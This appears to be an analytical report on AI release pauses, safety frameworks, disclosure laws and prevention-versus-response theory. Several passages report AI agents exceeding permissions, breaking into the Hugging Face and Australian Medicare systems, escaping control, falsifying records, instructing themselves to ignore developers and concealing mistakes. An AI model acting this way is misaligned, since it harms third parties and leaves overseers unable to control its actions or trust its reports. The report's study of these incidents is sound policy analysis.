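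Neither fault is a capability, so no capability threshold could have caught them directly. They matter under the framework because a very capable model needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour. The framework lets a safeguards report argue, among other things, that the model follows instructions and has shown very few signs of deception. A model that fails on both counts would need very strong outside controls to compensate.

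The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI. It came a day before the company's annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected sceptics to call the decision a publicity stunt but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

Outside experts mostly approved of the decision and disliked the way it was made. Three of them responded in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*:

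- Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed it but wanted independent oversight of such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying fault in place.
- Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone was debating the matter. Baronchelli added that the published information doesn't tell outsiders how likely the model was to cause harm.
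- Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules from governments, and thought that company talk about slowing down had changed little.

Jackson goes further and argues that OpenAI shouldn't be making this decision at all. Its agents had repeatedly attacked outside organisations, and it had taken weeks to tell Australian officials that one of the agents had got into government medical data. Even if OpenAI continues to choose well, its competitors have strong reasons to release models that it would hold back. Jackson's argument seems right, because nobody outside the company can say what standard the model had to meet, how far it fell short, or whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard if a rival had released something better that week.

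OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. On September 29 it updated Astra's system card to describe "dots", always-on agents that run on the existing GPT-6 Astra. The company therefore held back one model but kept giving its agents more independence.

### How much harm does a pause avert?

A pause is fairly good evidence that a rule or a test result changed what a company did, especially when the pause is expensive. Measuring how much harm the pause prevented is much harder, because no one can observe what would have happened without it.

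Suppose two experts estimate the chance that releasing Astra on August 7 without its new safeguards would have caused severe harm before September 3. One says 1 in 20 and the other says 1 in 2,000. If severe harm means $200 billion of damage, and the safeguards would have removed the risk completely, the delay was worth $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. OpenAI delayed the release and no such disaster followed, but both experts expected that result from a delay, so neither has a reason to change their estimate.

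An early release would hardly have settled the argument either. The first expert would have expected no disaster with a probability of 95%, and the second with a probability of 99.95%. If nothing had gone wrong, the odds in favour of the second expert would have risen by a factor of only 1.05. To raise them by a factor of 20 would take about 59 such releases in a row without a disaster:

(0.9995 / 0.95)⁵⁹ ≈ 20

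Nobody would want to run that experiment.

The benefit could be smaller than it looks for three other reasons. Attackers may use another company's model in the meantime. A model that a company withholds from the public can still do damage inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The company might have noticed the danger and delayed the release even without a framework.

Better measurements would narrow the range. If OpenAI published how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions and how serious the results were, outsiders could multiply that rate by the number of tasks people give such a model. One extra fault per 10,000 tasks would mean 5,000 more faults in 50 million tasks. That wouldn't be an estimate of disasters, but it would be much more useful than knowing only that the model fell short of an undisclosed standard.

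### Promises that changed

A company can also avoid breaking a rule by rewriting it. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed release only if a model's risk was "medium" or lower, and further development only if it was "high" or lower. The 2025 version dropped the medium level and allowed the release of models rated "high" if they had adequate safeguards. Fortune (2025) presented this as a loosening, and in part it was, but the old scores already took safeguards into account, so a very capable model with excellent safeguards could have counted as medium risk.

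Two other changes in 2025 are harder to defend as tidying up. OpenAI stopped treating political persuasion as one of the dangers its framework tracks, and now relies on its terms of use and monitoring after release to address it. It also added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI may use the clause only if it confirms the rival's release, announces the change, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions are useful, but the clause still makes OpenAI's minimum standard depend on how its least careful competitor behaves.

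In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a more basic promise, which was to pause training powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic explained in its revised policy that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections.

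A pause may do more harm than good if a careful company's customers, staff and influence go to a careless one. The strength of this argument depends on how long the pause lasts and what rivals do. OpenAI paused parts of its work for a few weeks in August and still released the most capable model it had offered widely. A short pause therefore seems manageable, but nobody has tried one that lasts a year.

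The argument is weak because every developer can say that it would stop if the others did, and then none of them stops. A commitment that a company drops under competition fails when people most need it, because a company is rarely tempted to release an unsafe model when it has no rivals. And if a company can drop a promise before it has to give anything up to keep it, outsiders have little reason to rely on its next one.

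Some companies missed a simpler commitment, which was to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies agreed to do this at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve frameworks existed, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not published one.

### Pausing alone or together

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic held that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might make a pause necessary. A company that doesn't pause may be safer than its competitors, or it may have less demanding rules. Independent reviews matter because outsiders can't otherwise tell which is true.

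If the main obstacle to pausing is that rivals won't, one remedy is for everyone to pause together. In June 2026, four months after it withdrew its own commitment, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios. The two positions are consistent, because a pause that binds every developer gives no advantage to careless ones. By August the leading companies had also signed a public letter about "pacing" the frontier, but Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Both were slowing some releases and giving some models to selected partners first.

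A joint pause would need a threshold that every company measures the same way, and current frameworks don't provide one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask different questions about biological weapons, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's. The companies would also have to keep replacing any shared test as models become too capable for it. Astra has already reached the top of ExploitBench, so that test can't measure how much better the next model is.

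## What do laws require before release and after it?

Unlike a safety framework, a law can bind a company's rivals as well as the company itself. By December 2026 the European Union and California had laws in force for developers of the most capable models, and New York had one due to take effect on January 1, 2027. These laws mostly require a plan before release and reports of certain incidents afterwards. None of the three requires a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. US law is stricter about medical devices, requiring the regulator's authorisation before sale for most devices that carry more than a low risk.

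| Law, and its status in December 2026 | Before release | While the system runs | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 9, 14, 72 and 73). The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the start. The European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 or August 2028. | Assess foreseeable risks, test the system, design it for human oversight | Collect data under a monitoring plan. People must be able to override or stop the system. | Report within 15 days of becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Correct, withdraw or recall the system. |
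| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the code of practice. Duties since August 2, 2025, fines possible since August 2, 2026. | Assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that signed the code also file a framework and a report on each model. | Keep assessing risks, and track incidents and near misses | Report without undue delay. Under the code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm. |
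| California's SB 53. In force since January 1, 2026. | Publish a safety framework, and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Follow the framework. Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act. Signed in December 2025, starts January 1, 2027. | Publish a safety plan | Follow the plan | Report within 72 hours |
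| US medical device law. In force. | Get authorisation, which can include a plan for later changes | Test each change as the plan specifies | Report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed. Recall faulty devices. |

The EU Act classifies a system as "high-risk" based on its use, such as screening job applicants or working as part of a medical device, so the clinic's prescription assistant would probably qualify. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, with the earlier date for uses such as hiring and the later one for AI inside regulated products. A company therefore has to check the amended law, not the 2024 text, for the dates that apply to its kind of system.

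### How much a plan has to contain

Article 9 makes a form of hazard analysis a legal duty. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them, test the system against metrics it chose in advance, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. The clinic's developer would clearly have had to plan for wrong doses, but lawyers could dispute whether a weight in pounds was reasonably foreseeable.

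California's law leaves more to the developer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, making it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that these thresholds are meant to spare smaller firms, and that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold when the law passed. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill set no particular standard. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

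Under SB 53, a company could comply with a weak plan if it described the plan honestly, but it must also follow what it has published. A promise such as OpenAI's to "halt further development" is therefore no longer purely voluntary, because the state can seek a penalty if the company breaks it. The company may still change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

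New York's law began as a stricter bill. In October 2025, MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, noted that Governor Kathy Hochul could request amendments before signing and might bring the bill closer to California's law, which she did. The main remaining differences are that New York's law sets a much shorter reporting deadline and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

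### Duties while a system is running

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its output, and stop it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, which probably contributed to Monday's overdose. A provider can comply by building the button and writing good instructions, but a tired doctor may still not read the draft. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting data on how the system performs in use.

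None of these laws requires an equivalent of the stop button for general-purpose models. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required a "kill switch" and made developers liable for harm, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The EU's code of practice covers monitoring. OpenAI and other developers signed it to show how they would meet their duties under the Act. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the code lists watching public forums and software repositories among the methods a company may use. It also makes near misses a reason to reassess a company's whole framework, though the term does not appear in the Act. The near-miss provision is probably the most useful part of the code for early planning, because it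 lets a company learn from incidents before serious harm occurs.

These requirements leave open who monitors the models. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that nonprofits such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

### Approving a change before anyone makes it

Requiring approval before release can make a product less safe if every later repair has to wait for approval too. In the US, a medical device maker must normally go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes and how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses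 their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application if it follows the agreed method.

The FDA gave an example in a 2019 discussion paper that led to the present system. Software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker expects to retrain the software on data from hospitals, and agrees with the FDA in advance that a new version may reduce false alarms as long as it detects instability at least as well as before.

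Suppose the current version catches 95% of unstable episodes in a fixed set of recordings and sounds 40 false alarms a day.

- A version that catches 95% with 25 false alarms can go into use under the plan.
- A version that catches 90% with 10 false alarms can't. The ward would be quieter, but the software would miss twice as many episodes.
- A version that predicts instability 15 minutes ahead needs fresh review, however accurate it is. This case comes from the FDA's paper. The maker never specified such a use, and doctors would have to decide what to do for a patient who still looks well.

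Using the system on a new group of patients would also need review if the plan didn't include it. A change to the plan itself would generally need review too.

This arrangement combines early planning with correction in operation better than any other law in the table. It works because the device has one function and the FDA knows how to measure how well it performs. A general-purpose model has no defined list of uses. A plan built on OpenAI's tests at the time would have allowed the flattering update to GPT-4o, because none of those tests measured flattery.

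### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Documents released in parliament give most of the dates, so the case is a good test of legal deadlines. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that someone had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it took both public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

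OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after searching back through billions of training and test runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

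Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Albanese raised the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. Hollingworth adds that three other government systems may have been affected.

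None of the laws in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. But we can ask what each deadline would have meant if it had covered the breach and the time had started on August 12:

- New York's 72 hours: August 15
- The EU code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach: August 17
- California's 15 days: August 27
- OpenAI's actual email: September 10

Any of these deadlines would have brought the warning forward by at least two weeks. This matters because the hole in the portal stayed open, and another attacker could have found it. But 83 days passed between the breach and the email, and 54 of them came before August 12, so the five-day rule would have cut the total only to 59 days. Reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors badly gets more time to report. Only a duty to monitor can shorten the first 54 days.

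The deadlines also apply only if the breach counts as an incident. California's definition mostly requires death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The EU's five-day category fits better, but the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market, and this agent was working inside OpenAI.

Even a report filed on time would not have gone to someone who could repair the Services Australia portal. Californian reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) explains that reports under the EU code go to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* allows the company, in some circumstances, to tell national cybersecurity bodies inside and outside the United States about flaws it finds. Calling Australia's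 cybersecurity body directly would probably have saved several of the nine days that officials lost after the email.

OpenAI could find the breach two months later only because it had kept its records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep such records, including agents' written reasoning, and give them to investigators who ask. SB 53 requires much less in an incident report. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model.

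### OpenAI's own deadlines

OpenAI announced a voluntary disclosure process on September 16, 2026, six days after it emailed Services Australia. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the process in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misbehavior by a model. OpenAI will publish the case within six business days if it is ready to disclose, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, go on a slower track, and the company gave no fixed limit for them. Security or legal obligations can delay publication in any of these cases. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can take it to senior leaders.

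The first two limits, counted from August 12, would have fallen on August 20 and August 28. But the Medicare breach involved a third party, so it would probably have gone on the slower track. The process is therefore loosest when an outsider most needs to know. OpenAI has a fair reason for this, because publishing a flaw before anyone has repaired it helps attackers. It could avoid the problem with a short deadline for telling the victim privately and a longer one for telling everyone else.

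The voluntary process goes further than the law in one respect, because it covers incidents that injure nobody and would rarely count as reportable. The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed that day included a model that wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers and models that tried to conceal mistakes during training. Other developers need to hear about such cases early. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI can also change its process at any time.

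### What regulators have done so far

The Hugging Face break-in was the first large test of SB 53, and the law didn't apply. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the incident below the reporting threshold. The statute counts four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
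- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first three plainly don't fit. The fourth arguably does, since the agents got around their limits and some falsified their records, but the state would have had to accept that this made a disaster with 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage materially more likely. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, which published Pho's article, reports that the law didn't cover later incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

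On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws to sue OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

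The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control, which would matter under any reporting law. The attorney general writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. According to the technical report, OpenAI's staff made the connection themselves and then told Hugging Face. Someone could also argue that OpenAI was aware on June 27, when its on-call staff traced the suspicious activity to the test. In that case, a 15-day deadline would have passed on July 12, during the attack.

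Other investigations are at an earlier stage. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports at the end of September of a wider inquiry into OpenAI and other developers by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

OpenAI has filed at least one serious incident report in Europe. It concerned a dormant German-language wiki where OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts. Hennis doubts that the Act required the report, because the agents caused no death, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which may have made filing easier. The Commission confirmed in September that it was examining the report, but it announced no enforcement step.

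Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed on time, because neither side has disclosed when the report arrived. Californian reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymized summary that won't identify the models involved, according to Johnson (2025), a reporter at CalMatters. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, but so little is published that it is impossible to say how well developers comply with either law.

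### Three bills in Congress, none of them law

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but as of September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

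The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its first version, from July, would have replaced state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

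The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public use. It would therefore cover the conditions under which the Medicare and Hugging Face agents were running. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

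Congress would have to move fast, because bills that haven't passed when the current session ends in early January lapse and must be reintroduced. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. SB 53 doesn't require audits, so this adds a safeguard, but a president can drop a policy more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

### Too late, or too much?

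Critics who think these laws act too late have the stronger evidence so far. California's definition left out the most serious known attack by a developer's own agents. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after it began to suspect the model was Critical.

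Much of the delay in reporting comes from rules that require reports only after harm has happened, which legislators could change. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists whether to require actual harm as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. California mostly requires it, which keeps the number of reports down. But if OpenAI had reported every one of its 80 or so losses of control, a small office could have read them all.

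Critics on the other side say such duties slow down developers and favour companies that can afford lawyers. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53, according to Maginative. The revenue limit addresses much of this concern. If complying took ten full-time staff at $300,000 a year each, the total of $3 million would be 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company fully covered, and a far smaller share for the largest.

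The penalties are also small. IT Pro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* reports that legislators cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with a turnover of $500 million, that is 0.2% of turnover, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $15 million. A large developer that expected to lose more than $1 million from a month's delay might rationally pay the Californian fine.

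The objection about burden is more convincing against licensing. If the regulator took a month to approve each version, a developer that found a dangerous fault would have to choose between leaving the faulty model running and withdrawing it until the regulator approved the repair. The MONITOR Act would work better with something like the FDA's change plans, so that developers could restrict a model or restore an approved version immediately. Retraining that adds new abilities would still have to wait for review. The regulator would have to decide which changes to a general-purpose model add new abilities, but developers often can't tell until they test the result.

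## When is it better to prevent harm, and when to respond to it?

A licensing law shifts effort to before release and may slow repairs afterwards. Long before AI, people argued about whether this was a good tradeoff for cars, medicines and nuclear power. Many of the arguments came from two writers in the 1980s.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

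Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could have changed almost anything about it, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Later everyone could see these effects, but the car had become what Collingridge called entrenched. So many other things depended on it that changing it meant changing them too.

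David Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem of controlling technology. He advised people to make decisions they could easily correct, where mistakes are found quickly, do little damage and are cheap to fix. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Training a leading AI model has most of these features, while editing its system prompt has none. A decision to publish a model's weights is extremely hard to correct.

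Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some idea of what might go wrong. Engineers in 1908 could not have predicted later air pollution or priced a system for monitoring it. The money would also be wasted if the mistakes turned out to be trivial. Croy concludes that prediction comes in degrees, and that developers should pursue some correctable options rather than insist that every option be correctable.

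It seems that AI developers can prepare for a type of harm without predicting the specific incident. In early 2026 nobody could have predicted that an agent would break into the Medicare portal, but developers could predict that some agents would exceed their permissions. That was enough to justify keeping logs and a means of stopping the agents.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought that modern societies put too much effort into prevention. His *Anticipation versus Resilience* distinguishes two strategies. Anticipation means trying to avoid hazards that are still hypothetical, for example by banning a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, for example by having an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases.

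In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that resilience is usually better. Planners spend money on dangers that never arrive and miss others that do, when they could have spent it on knowledge and general capacity, which help with unforeseen dangers. Prevention also sacrifices benefits. For example, banning a drug to avoid its side effects also keeps it from the patients it would cure.

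According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Short's review of the book, Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can both predict the change and know what to do about it. The clinic's rule against doses above the adult maximum met both conditions, but the problem with pounds did not, so the clinic had to rely on its staff to limit the damage.

Short objects, among other things, that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society and pays little attention to who gets which. People who suffer from someone else's experiment may not be consoled by a benefit to the public as a whole. Hugging Face and the Australian government, for instance, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's trial and error.

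Wildavsky also relies on backups and competition to divide risks, but Short points out that this works only if the parts fail independently. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, so one that checks another may miss them.

Finally, Wildavsky argues that society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, so new things must do more good than harm. Short replies that many of these hazards existed before scientists discovered them through careful monitoring. Some of that monitoring might not have existed if governments had followed Wildavsky's preferences. If so, some of the resilience Wildavsky admired came from anticipation.

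The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A decade before the book, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) described a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, so people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Much of the present disagreement is about whether advanced AI creates such a situation.

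### Learning through gradual release

Gradual release is meant to avoid Collingridge's dilemma by producing knowledge while change is still easy. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that developers can't get all of this knowledge in a laboratory because a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their social and economic lives. By giving its long-running model to some staff before anyone else, OpenAI learned that the model tended to work around restrictions.

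Staged release works when harm grows with the number of users, appears before the next stage begins, and stops when the developer withdraws the model. Dangerous knowledge doesn't meet the first condition, because one user with a pathogen design may be enough to cause severe harm. Models with open weights don't meet the third, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

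Slow harm is difficult to respond to because even a technology that is released gradually can become entrenched before the harm shows. Suppose a developer gives a medical assistant to 1% of its customers and doubles the number every month, so that everyone has it after seven months. If doctors who rely on the assistant lose some skill, but the loss takes a year to show, the first sign appears when every customer has been using the assistant for at least five months. By then the clinics may have reorganised their work around it, and withdrawing it would also do harm.

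The case for prevention is strongest for harms that are both very large and permanent, because the people affected may be unable to recover and use what they learned. A clinic can recover from one wrong prescription, but a society might not recover from an engineered pandemic, and the lesson would come too late to be of much use. The usual objection to gradual release is that some harms cannot be undone, but delay can also do irreversible harm, such as when a patient dies while waiting for a better medicine.

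### A simple model

Some of this fits into a short formula. Let p be the chance of a harm, and L the loss it would cause if nobody responded. A later response can avert a share r of that loss, which leaves an expected loss of p·L·(1−r). If an early measure removes a share e of the risk, it is worth its cost c when

e·p·L·(1−r) > c

Suppose that p is 2%, L is $500 million and e is 50%. If a response can avert 90% of the loss, the early measure is worth $0.5 million. If a response can avert only 10%, it is worth $4.5 million. If the measure costs $2 million, a company should buy it only if r is below 60%.

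Prevention and response can partly replace each other. Raising r from 10% to 90% would save $8 million on average without the early measure, but only $4 million with it, because the measure has already removed half the risk.

However, many early decisions work by raising r. If keeping old versions and good logs raised r from 10% to 50%, it would save $4 million without making the harm any less likely.

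The model leaves out a good deal:

- Uncertainty about p: if the true chance lies anywhere between 0.2% and 20%, the measure worth $4.5 million could be worth $450,000 or $45 million.
- Who pays: a company that bears a tenth of the loss would value that measure at $450,000, even though it is worth $4.5 million to everyone together.
- Lost benefits: an early measure may delay something useful or cause new faults. Wildavsky would insist on adding these to c.
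- Learning: the formula describes a single decision, but a developer that waits may find out more about p and L, and a developer that responds to a small incident may prevent a large one.
- Ruin: a company that can't survive a loss of $500 million shouldn't treat a 2% chance of it like a bill for $10 million.

Averages also hide a problem that matters particularly for AI. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use a similar measure of risk, the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They observe that most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. A response will probably work better on the first sort than on the second. Suppose incidents divide as follows:

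| Kind of incident | Share of incidents | Loss without a response | Share a response averts | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | $50 million | 95% | $2.5 million |
| Catastrophic | 10% | $4,550 million | 5% | $4,322.5 million |

The average loss is still $500 million, and the average incident has an r of 86%. Using those averages in the formula gives the early measure a value of $0.7 million. Calculating each row separately gives about $4.3 million, because nearly all the remaining loss comes from the incidents where response fails. A developer with an excellent record of handling ordinary incidents could easily make the mistake of relying on the averages.

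### Do late fixes cost more?

Engineers often justify early work by saying that the cost of fixing a software fault rises steeply with time, perhaps a hundredfold. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced this claim to its sources. Nearly every citation led to a 1981 book by Barry Boehm or to related work. The book used data from large systems of the 1970s. A later report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book drew on real project data, and four of the others were made-up examples.

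The researchers then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time by the minute and recorded when each fault arose and when they removed it. To estimate the time per fault, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of faults it dealt with. The table gives the median number of minutes.

| Stage at which the team removed the fault | Fault in the requirements | Fault in the code |
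|---|---|---|
| First review | 13 | 10 |
| Testing one unit | 10 | 12 |
| Testing units together | 33 | 14 |
| Testing the whole system | 24 | 13 |

Some late fixes took two or three times as long as early ones, but none took close to a hundred times as long. The only statistically significant difference in the study was for faults from the planning stage, which took 24 minutes to fix when found in unit testing, compared with 8 when found in the first review.

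This is good evidence against a universal law, but it isn't an experiment. All the projects used the same management method, the Team Software Process, which requires frequent reviews and may itself prevent expensive surprises. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed it. The projects were also mostly small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days.

The biggest limit of Menzies and colleagues' study is that its data stop before delivery. Toshiba and IBM staff had reported at workshops that faults in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, though nobody has published the underlying figures. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes those ratios.

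Some parts of an AI system are harder to fix late than others. A system prompt, for example, is much easier to change than a model's training data. The study also measured only developers' time, which can be very small compared with the harm a fault causes.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that would have taken minutes to fix. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installing new software on eight servers missed one. That server still held code the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that had once switched that code on.

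When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending out orders without tracking whether it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. The eventual losses came to about $10 million for each minute of trading.

Prevention would have taken very little work. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to review the installation, a check that might have taken an hour. The response also failed. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading had gone wrong, staff tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse.

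A single case can't show how often such failures happen, but it can be strong evidence about what causes them. Investigators could trace each step through the code, emails and orders. The lesson applies fairly well to AI agents, which also act quickly and in large numbers. In particular, a rollback is safe only if the old version still works with the systems around it. Knight's staff had an hour and a half of warning and could change the software quickly, but they had no alarm they would read and no rehearsed stop procedure.

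### Can a pause make things worse?

Stock exchanges have long experience with pauses. On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell several per cent within minutes and then recovered, in what is now called the flash crash. During the fall, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. The SEC and the US futures regulator reported that prices stabilised and began to recover soon after trading resumed. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but nobody knows how prices would have moved without it.

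In 1994, Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin matched trading halts on the New York Stock Exchange with periods when a share's price had moved by a similar amount but trading had continued. On the first full day after a halt, prices were 50% to 115% more volatile than after the matched periods. This doesn't prove that halts cause volatility, because exchanges tend to halt a share when important news is coming, and matching on past price movements can't fully correct for that.

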